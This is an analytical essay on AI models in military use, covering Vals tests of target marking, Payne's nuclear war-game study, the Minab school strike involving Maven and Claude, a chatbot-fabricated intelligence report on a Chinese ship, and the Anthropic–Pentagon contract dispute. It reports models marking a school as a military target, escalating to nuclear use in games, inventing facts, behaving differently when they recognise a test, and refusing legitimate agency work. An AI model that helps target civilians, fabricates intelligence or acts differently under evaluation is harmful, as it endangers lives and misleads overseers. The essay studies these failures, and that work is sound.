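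The Vals researchers link the change in Claude's behavior to its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. They note that the version published in January 2026 lacks the earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic presumably changed much else between the two models. Only Anthropic could test whether the constitution was responsible, by training otherwise identical models on the old and new versions.

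Vals also used real satellite pictures of Minab, where a school stands beside a military compound. NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of its responses and that OpenAI's three models never did. Opus 5.5 was not yet available when the United States struck the school on the first day of the war, so the result doesn't show what part Claude played in that strike. It is also hard to tell from these figures whether OpenAI's models are better at recognising a school or more reluctant to mark any target. In the drone tests, OpenAI's larger models marked few targets of any kind in response to plain requests.

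Developers' published rules were a poor guide to these results. The rules that Anthropic announced on 8 October forbid anyone to build targeting software with Claude, and OpenAI prohibits the use of its public models for violence. But those rules are for customers, and the models did not reliably enforce them. According to Vals, no automatic filter ever blocked a request. Anthropic's own national-security tests measure how well AI can do such work, not whether Claude would refuse it. The company called the Vals results "not acceptable". A spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* said the company had been working on additional safeguards before the report came out. If so, Anthropic probably knew there was a gap, though not necessarily how large it was.

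The spokesperson also said that the tests measured image recognition, not Claude's competence in real operations. Vals says that current models are too slow to guide a drone in real time. It is more worried that someone will use them to label large amounts of combat video, which could then train a faster autonomous targeting system. That system could learn the labelling errors even if no one had asked a language model to attack anything.

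Vals tested commercial models, and the versions that armed forces use may refuse less. The Intercept (2026) reports that Pentagon contract papers with OpenAI call for "minimal refusal rates". The refusal rates that Vals measured are therefore a poor guide to how often a military model would refuse. The recognition errors that Vals found are more likely to carry over, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at distinguishing a school from a barracks.

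### How far games can predict war

"No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes, and a score in his game does not predict how a war would go. But militaries are starting to use language models to play war games. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build Thunderforge, a system that uses language models to draft operation plans and test them in automated war games. Drinkall reports that its first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

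Payne's game closely resembles the real use of a tool of that kind. If the model that plays the enemy never makes concessions, as in his games, a plan that relies on the enemy backing down will fail in every run, and officers may choose a more forceful plan instead. Opponents in those games de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Planners could easily mistake such a figure for evidence about how real governments behave, when it partly reflects the model and the scoring.

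Models may also play differently because they recognise that the crisis is a game. Claude's reasoning in Payne's study sometimes referred to "the scenario" and to its instructions, so it evidently recognised that it was following a script. The Vals results show how much difference such recognition can make, at least to a model's willingness to help. These experiments do not show whether a model would be more cautious if it took a nuclear crisis to be real. Running the same crisis with and without signs that it is a game would give a partial answer, though the model might still suspect a test when the signs were removed.

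Small samples weaken some findings more than others. Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give statistical confidence in all of them. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is large enough to take seriously, but Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, which is too little evidence to estimate how often it would do so again. With Drinkall's 30 runs per model, the civilian target rate for Llama could be anywhere between about 2 and 5. More runs would make these estimates more precise at little cost.

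Human players also escalate in war games, and Payne's game had no human players to compare with the models. He told Q Radio (2026) that "in comparison to humans" all the models were prepared to cross from conventional to tactical nuclear war, but he was comparing them with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. He concedes that 80 years may be too short a record to show how strong the taboo against nuclear use is. Leaders in a real crisis also have far more to fear than players in a game. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that highly abstract computer war games lead to more nuclear use because they hide the human suffering, an effect that would apply to people as well as models. The experts in Lamparth's study are a better comparison, but the models in that study are now more than two years old. Payne has put his code online, so a military staff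 college could have its officers play the same scenarios, with the same deadlines and scoring, and compare their choices with those of current models.

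## What did two AI-related errors in the 2026 Iran war show?

Researchers can't rerun the US war with Iran as they can a simulated crisis, and most of its records are secret, but journalists have reconstructed two errors from it in some detail. On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot's help.

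### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Bloomberg reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an inquiry, which began in March. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon has not published it. The public knows its findings mainly through a Bloomberg report of September 2026, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's main sources were officials who had worked on the inquiry and asked not to be named. They could share only part of what they knew, so the full report may differ from Bloomberg's account.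 Hindustan Times reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The officials could explain much of the failure by tracing one wrong database entry through the targeting process, without knowing how any AI model works inside. Their account casts doubt on President Trump's statement in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

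### An outdated entry

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website. But American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

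In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded comments about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, where planners get their information about targets.

Anthropic and Palantir probably did not know about that note. They could have foreseen in general terms that some entries would be out of date, as in any large database of buildings, and that software would pass on old labels along with current ones. The government owned both systems, so it was in a much better position to discover the gap between them. Its staff could have entered a test correction in one system and checked whether it appeared in the other.

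### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an opening assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that planners had only days to assess and approve these targets. If they had three days and worked around the clock, they would have had a little over four minutes per target, or about 43 minutes if ten teams worked in parallel. With Maven, much of the work on target lists took minutes instead of hours.

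Maven listed the Minab site under its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all examine a target before anyone fires, in a process the military calls the kill chain. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the label stayed high throughout. The reviewers were poor checks on one another because they all relied on the same entry. For example, a lawyer could correctly conclude that the military may attack a Revolutionary Guard base and still approve a strike on a school, because the label was out of date.

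Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the military's civilian harm mitigation teams, the staff most likely to ask whether the Minab site was still a base, had reviewed it. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The teams map the people and buildings around a proposed target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut a number of the teams by about 90 per cent overall, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials attributed the lack of a review partly to these cuts and partly to a decision to keep the teams out of planning and operations.

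It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. At one hour per target, even the old team of ten would have needed 100 hours per person to review 1,000 targets, so it would have had to choose which to examine. A building just outside the wall of a base should have been a priority, but someone would first have had to look at a recent image.

The Pentagon could have foreseen that less time and fewer reviewers would let more errors through. Anthropic and Palantir had no say over staffing, but a company that sells a tool for preparing targets in minutes can foresee that its customer will prepare more targets. It could also test how many errors reviewers miss at that speed.

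### What officers expected of Maven

The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear where that expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company wasn't responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and said no evidence showed its software was at fault.

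Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but its position is plausible. If the contract did not require a check on how old the intelligence was, Maven could have worked exactly as specified. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts supported the company, saying the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that staff who use tools like Maven quite often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

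If that is common, both Palantir and the Pentagon should have expected it. Palantir could have asked officers at Central Command what they thought Maven checked, because it employs former senior officers to keep the software running in secure military settings, some of them with high-level clearances at the command's headquarters in Tampa. Anthropic had much less chance of discovering the misunderstanding, because its model was one component of another company's product.

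After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and for errors that reviewers may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, they have already caught some anomalies. Minab's entry was therefore probably not the only one with a problem, though the anomalies may have been minor. The new functions would have been much more likely to save the school if they compared its label with recent satellite images, because the main database contained the old label and nothing to contradict it.

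The new check could also make officers less careful. Suppose officers on their own catch 50 per cent of outdated entries, and the new check catches 40 per cent. If officers then rely on the check so heavily that they catch only 10 per cent of the entries it misses, 54 per cent of outdated entries will get through, up from 50 per cent. If the check caught 80 per cent, only 18 per cent would get through, even with equally careless officers.

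### Did AI choose the target?

No public evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. AI's part in selecting the site is less clear. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several sources who told CNN that Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets for commanders. At the start of the war, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

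Several people with military experience blame human failures instead. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. According to Military Times, they pointed to outdated data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

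They are probably right about the data. But AI may also have contributed, and the officials who worked on the inquiry cited both the old entry and excessive reliance on Maven. The available evidence doesn't show whether Claude's ranking affected the selection of the Minab site. Suppose planners had room for 1,000 targets on the first day. If their own criteria placed the site 300th, Claude's ranking would have made no difference. If their criteria placed it 1,400th and Claude moved it up to 900th, the ranking was one of the causes, even though the mistaken label came from people. Investigators could settle this by repeating the selection without Claude's ranking, if Maven kept a record of the inputs.

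There is no public evidence that Claude drafted a legal justification for the Minab site, but such a draft could also have contributed. If Claude wrote one from the old entry, it would have read as well as a justification for a real base, and a hurried lawyer would have had little reason to question it.

### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the second error on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report was based on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so this account has even less official support than the one about Minab.

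Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

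One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding would very likely have caused a serious dispute, but nobody can say whether China would have used force.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, so outsiders can't tell what kind of error it was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, the usual term for a model's invention of facts. It may have been one, but the chatbot could also have misjudged real industrial equipment that has both ordinary and nuclear uses, such as a vacuum pump. A colleague could have caught an invented pump by looking for it in the manifest, but only a specialist would have known that a real one was harmless.

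Developers and intelligence agencies already knew that language models invent facts. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating a language model like a "crazy, drunk friend" (Fortune, 2024). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The models tested were older than today's and had to answer from memory, so an analyst who supplies the documents should see fewer invented answers. The benchmark doesn't measure how likely the error about the ship was. A developer could have predicted that some analyst would eventually receive a false answer, but not when or about what.

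Even a very low error rate would produce many errors at the scale of the Pentagon's chatbot use. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If they entered 30 million prompts and one in 100,000 led to a false statement in an official report, there would be 300 false statements. It isn't known whether the analyst used this service.

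There may have been no integrator like Palantir in this case. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times. If so, the developer's tests of its civilian chatbot would be a better guide to the military version than they are to Maven, but they still wouldn't cover the mix of public sources and intercepted communications that the chatbot used here.

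### How formatting hid the error

The second use of AI, to format the report, probably worked as intended, and that made the error more dangerous. Officers usually rely on reports in the standard format because they expect a trained analyst to have weighed the sources and marked any doubts. A chatbot can reproduce the format in seconds even if nobody has done that work. A developer who tested only the formatting request would have seen a well-written report and found nothing to correct.

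The military was best placed to foresee this problem because it knew how much weight officers give to the format. It also had some warning, since comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, cited by The Maritime Executive. But different parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules, and officials said they had no single standard for checking the systems' output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

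The late check worked, but it isn't known what prompted officials to look again. If the check was a routine step before any boarding, the military has a reliable safeguard, at least for operations with hours of preparation. If it happened only because one officer had doubts, the next false report may get through. A few similar errors could already have gotten through without becoming public, since journalists can report only the errors that somebody discovers.

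### Why people accept a machine's output

Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong answer, as the analyst apparently did with the cargo. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system didn't warn them. The officers who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence were at risk of this, since they could take the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use such advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a supposed AI system and others from a supposed human analyst, and they could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most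 knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the task's difficulty and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

This is bad news for a military that gives chatbots to more than a million people in a few months, because many of them will go from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little. The way the adviser is described also affects trust. If officers hear that Maven is central to modern warfare, they may trust it on tasks that it doesn't perform. But the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment is better evidence that knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained officer would accept a wrong label.

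Newer research concerns language models. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In February, Princeton researchers found that flattering chatbots gave people false confidence and reinforced their existing beliefs.

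Kane and Chaudhry warn that people may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They also warn that soldiers may stop using a model if nobody has identified its weaknesses. A developer could study both tendencies by watching officers work with its model.

Automation bias only partly explains the two errors. The commanders who prepared to board the ship apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. They trusted a report from a colleague. Some reviewers of the Minab target may likewise have trusted the intelligence database rather than Maven. Training these people to be sceptical of AI would have done little good. If the report had been labelled as relying on a chatbot's interpretation of the manifest, the commanders would have had a reason to check earlier. A date beside the Minab entry might have given the reviewers a similar reason.

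### Testing the whole chain

Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, report 13,000 American strikes over 38 days. Anyone familiar with old databases could have predicted that at least one of so many strikes would hit the wrong building. The interactions behind the two errors were harder to predict. At Minab, reviewers relied on one entry while some staff thought Maven was checking it. On the ship, a false answer became convincing because a harmless formatting tool made it look official. No public evidence shows that anyone had tested either combination before the war.

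Armed forces could look for such combinations by planting errors in an exercise. Staff could add 20 outdated entries to a list of 1,000 targets, such as former barracks that are now schools, and count how many pass every review at wartime speed. If the process let through only one outdated entry in ten, the exercise would have an 88 per cent chance of exposing the problem. Even if reviewers caught all 20, the true rate of missed entries could be as high as about 14 per cent. In a similar exercise, staff could give analysts a harmless cargo manifest with suspicious-looking items and see whether a false report leads to an order to board.

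Only the military could run these exercises in full, because it controls the databases, the reviewers and the timetable. Palantir could help by building planted entries into Maven. Anthropic could test a smaller part of the process by measuring how often Claude flags an old label when a newer satellite image contradicts it. Even a model that always flagged such labels could not have protected the school unless someone had given it the newer image.

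## Who knows more about a deployed model, its developer or the military?

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike. He added that doing so would not have broken the company's limits on military use. At least three months after the strike, Amodei could say less about Claude's part in it, if any, than an officer with access to Maven's records could.

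Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, how each version performed in tests and which kinds of request it tends to handle badly. Palantir knows how Maven passes data to the model and displays the answers. The Pentagon knows the missions, the documents that staff give the model and what happened afterwards, and it keeps much of this secret.

Some of the most useful figures combine what the developer knows with what the military knows. Suppose Anthropic's tests show that Claude leaves out a crucial report in 1 of every 200 assessments, and officers at Central Command catch nine of every ten such omissions. One assessment in 2,000 would then mislead someone. Anthropic can measure how often Claude omits a crucial report, but not how often officers notice. The Pentagon could measure both, since it has the real documents, but only if it assigned people to compare assessments with their sources.

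### Inside a classified network

The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet and opens them only to people with security clearance. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. The best evidence about what Anthropic can see on these networks is a sworn statement that Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, gave in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on the statement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

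Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It can't read the prompts. Automatic safeguards on the commercial version of Claude look for harmful activity and can sometimes stop it, while on Claude Gov a program only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The company's usage policy is a contract term that it has no technical means of enforcing. It also can't alter the model or shut it down. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch".

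Anthropic's description of itself deserves less suspicion than most companies' because the government had strong reason to contradict it and did not. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second sworn statement a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

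Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy stated that a deployed model is static, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it rather than update it like ordinary software. He is right, but distribution shift can still make a static model less accurate as the war changes. The Pentagon would see the decline first, but would need Anthropic to train the replacement.

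Before a new version of Claude goes into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to whatever feedback the Pentagon chooses to give.

That feedback seems to have been limited. Ramasamy said that, apart from the dispute over its contract, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. His statement describes events of April 2026, so he made it well after the war with Iran had begun. If he meant to include the weeks since the war began, either Claude had made no mistake worth mentioning or nobody had told Anthropic about one. Given how much work the military was doing with Claude, it seems more likely that nobody had told Anthropic.

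The only fault that Anthropic clearly heard about was a refusal. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners on a fix. Users notice a refusal at once but may never notice that a fluent assessment has left out a report, so a developer that depends on complaints will hear about refusals much more often than omissions.

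The secrecy also prevents developers from using their best method for forecasting everyday behaviour, which is to replay real conversations with a new model. Anthropic has no Claude Gov conversations to replay. The Pentagon could run the replay itself and send Anthropic only the error counts, which would presumably need much less protection than the conversations.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, describes a different way to supply a classified network. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI operates the safeguards itself, including classifiers that it can update. These programs sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. Some OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers are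 "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

If this works as described, OpenAI will know far more about classified use of its models than Anthropic did. But it will still know more about requests to the models than about their results. A classifier might catch an order to pick a target without human approval, but it couldn't detect that a building on the target list had become a school. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its cleared staff may pass what they learn to the colleagues who train the next model, most of whom presumably lack clearance.

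The company is too confident when it argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. A weapon out of radio contact does need one, but a drone with a data link could get its target from a model in a data centre. Current models are too slow to steer a drone in real time, but choosing a target may take only one response from the model.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit is as strict as those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that later changes won't loosen it. All this is OpenAI's own account of its intentions, written a day after the deal. Its claim to keep full control of its safeguards also seems at odds with the "minimal refusal rates"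 in the contract papers that The Intercept described.

### How the dispute began

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for military customers were already looser than its civilian ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

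Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses for three months. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

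Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. When the war with Iran began the next day, Claude was still part of Maven.

### The case for Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns what its model can do. In its legal complaint, Anthropic judges that Claude cannot "safely or reliably" carry out autonomous lethal warfare. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

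A lawful use can still exceed what a tool can do. The law may allow a builder to lift a 20-tonne beam, but he should follow the maker's rating if his crane is rated for only ten tonnes. Anthropic has seen more of Claude's training and testing than anyone else. In a fully autonomous weapon, no officer would be there to notice a mistake before it killed someone. Anthropic also can't watch how the Pentagon uses Claude or step in if a use goes badly, so it has to set any limits in advance.

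The company kept the same two limits through roughly two years of work with the government, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. It did not ask to judge particular strikes, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The case for the government's choice

Michael's argument starts from the fact that a supplier can't foresee what a war will require. If a hundred drones were approaching a warship and the crew couldn't approve each shot in time, letting software choose the targets would be risky, but so would waiting. The Navy knows how its older guns perform, how many sailors are aboard and what else is in the area, while the developer knows none of this. The developer may know that its model makes mistakes, but the captain has to compare those mistakes with what will happen if he doesn't use the model.

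According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. If Michael's account is right, the offer was impractical, because an officer would have had to describe a secret operation by telephone to an executive who could see neither the prompts nor the battlefield, and then wait for an answer.

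Contracts also outlast models. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was to run for two years, and a limit that suits one version of Claude might be too strict or too lax for its replacement. Accountability is another issue, because voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a defence secretary, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over his department.

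I think Anthropic is better placed to say how Claude behaves, and the government is entitled to decide which risks its forces take. But the government can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about. A contract could require the developer to disclose every failure it found in testing and let the Pentagon decide whether to accept the risks, with the developer free to stop selling if it objects.

Anthropic worried that Claude would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse when it was needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said there remained a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges were right about the technology, but their description fits every supplier's language models. The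 government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

### Other developers and outside critics

OpenAI opposed the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every developer. It also criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, which fairly described Anthropic's position on classified networks. Google supplied the first model for GenAI.mil in December 2025, and in January Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would also use xAI's Grok. Both companies have presumably accepted terms close to "all lawful uses", since Hegseth ordered that month that the department's AI contracts include that phrase.

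Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, whereas OpenAI says that several leading developers broadly share its limits. Both statements could be true if the companies hold these views but don't insist on them in negotiations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

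According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, argued in an October court filing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons later. They also argued that no company can promise safe products if the Pentagon may impose the same punishment for any safeguard it dislikes.

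Anthropic's limits have critics too, and Dorsey's objection that companies set limits mainly on extreme cases applies closely to them. Amodei has said that using Claude in connection with the Minab strike would have been within the rules. In October, seven months after the strike, Anthropic announced a ban on building targeting software.

### The courts and the removal of Claude

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Lin ruled one of them unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, that the law behind the designation covers sabotage by an adversary, and that there was no sign of any.

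On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required no bad motive under the second law, only that Claude might fail to cooperate in an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority held that the company could still influence the model through training and future updates.

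The appeals court treated the refusals at the health agency as evidence that Claude might be unreliable for the military, while Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had dealt with the problem. The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the two versions have different safeguards. They do show that a developer's choices can surprise a government user, and Vals later found that how readily Claude helps can change greatly from one version to the next.

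On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

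By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven. Michael was more guarded in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer did not rule out other work, such as finding weaknesses in software.

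### What is each side's word worth?

How far a statement should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false. Let U mean that a model is unreliable for some use, and S that its developer says so. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(\text{not }U\mid S)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid \text{not }U)}$$

Suppose an observer initially thinks U is as likely to be true as false. If the developer would give the warning 90 per cent of the time when U was true and 30 per cent of the time when it was false, the observer should put the chance of U at 75 per cent after hearing the warning. If a false warning would harm the developer so much that it would give one only 10 per cent of the time when U was false, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

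Anthropic's warning was costly. The company had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it later estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic also had something to gain, because it sells itself as the careful developer and a ban on autonomous weapons protects it from blame, but few companies would invent a fault in their main product at that price.

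Knowing that a model is unreliable is also easier than knowing that it is reliable. A developer that has watched Claude fail at simple versions of a task needs no secret data to predict trouble with the hard version. The errors that Vals found in target marking support the same prediction. But Anthropic knows only about the model. An integrator might give Claude a small role in a weapon and have simpler software block anything outside a narrow zone at sea, and Anthropic would have to test that whole system to know how reliable it was. The emails that Lin quotes in her account of the facts also lack error rates that the Pentagon could have used to check the claim instead of having to trust it.

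Anthropic's acceptance of other military uses deserves less weight. By selling Claude for intelligence work, the company implied that the model was good enough for it, but it had a commercial interest in that opinion and could not see the results.

The Pentagon is better placed than any developer to know how a model has performed in war, but its assurances are weak evidence at present. An official who wants to keep a useful tool might call it ready 95 per cent of the time when it is ready and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. An observer who thought the tool had a 50 per cent chance of being ready would then raise that estimate to only 54 per cent after hearing the official's assurance. Secrecy makes such assurances even weaker evidence, because outsiders are unlikely to find out when an official is wrong.

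Michael's warnings about Claude need the same caution. On 2 March he wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat", and two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a sign that the stated reason was not the real one.

The punishment may also have reduced what outsiders can learn from the companies that stayed. Before February 2026, a supplier that voiced doubts about a military use risked losing a contract. Now it also has to fear losing its other customers who work for the Pentagon. If fewer companies speak up as a result, their silence will be weaker evidence about whether their models are ready.

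The Pentagon could make its claims more credible by letting cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command check them against the records. After a serious error, it could also tell a developer such as Anthropic whether its model was involved and what information the model had received. The developer could then test whether its newer models make the same mistake.

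## Did the makers of nuclear, chemical and civilian technologies foresee their effects in war?

Makers of earlier technologies also tried to predict what would happen when armed forces used them, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, draws on this history in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He expects armed forces that adopt complex, opaque and novel technologies to suffer accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. He writes that, on a number of occasions, the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

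Danzig gives several reasons. Even clever people can understand such technologies only up to a point, and nobody has much experience with them. New systems also interact with one another and with the enemy's. Rivals soon copy a successful weapon, and some will spend less on safety. Deterrence doesn't help, because the threat of retaliation can discourage an attack but not an accident. Danzig also sees little and declining benefit in keeping a person "in the loop" to approve what a machine does.

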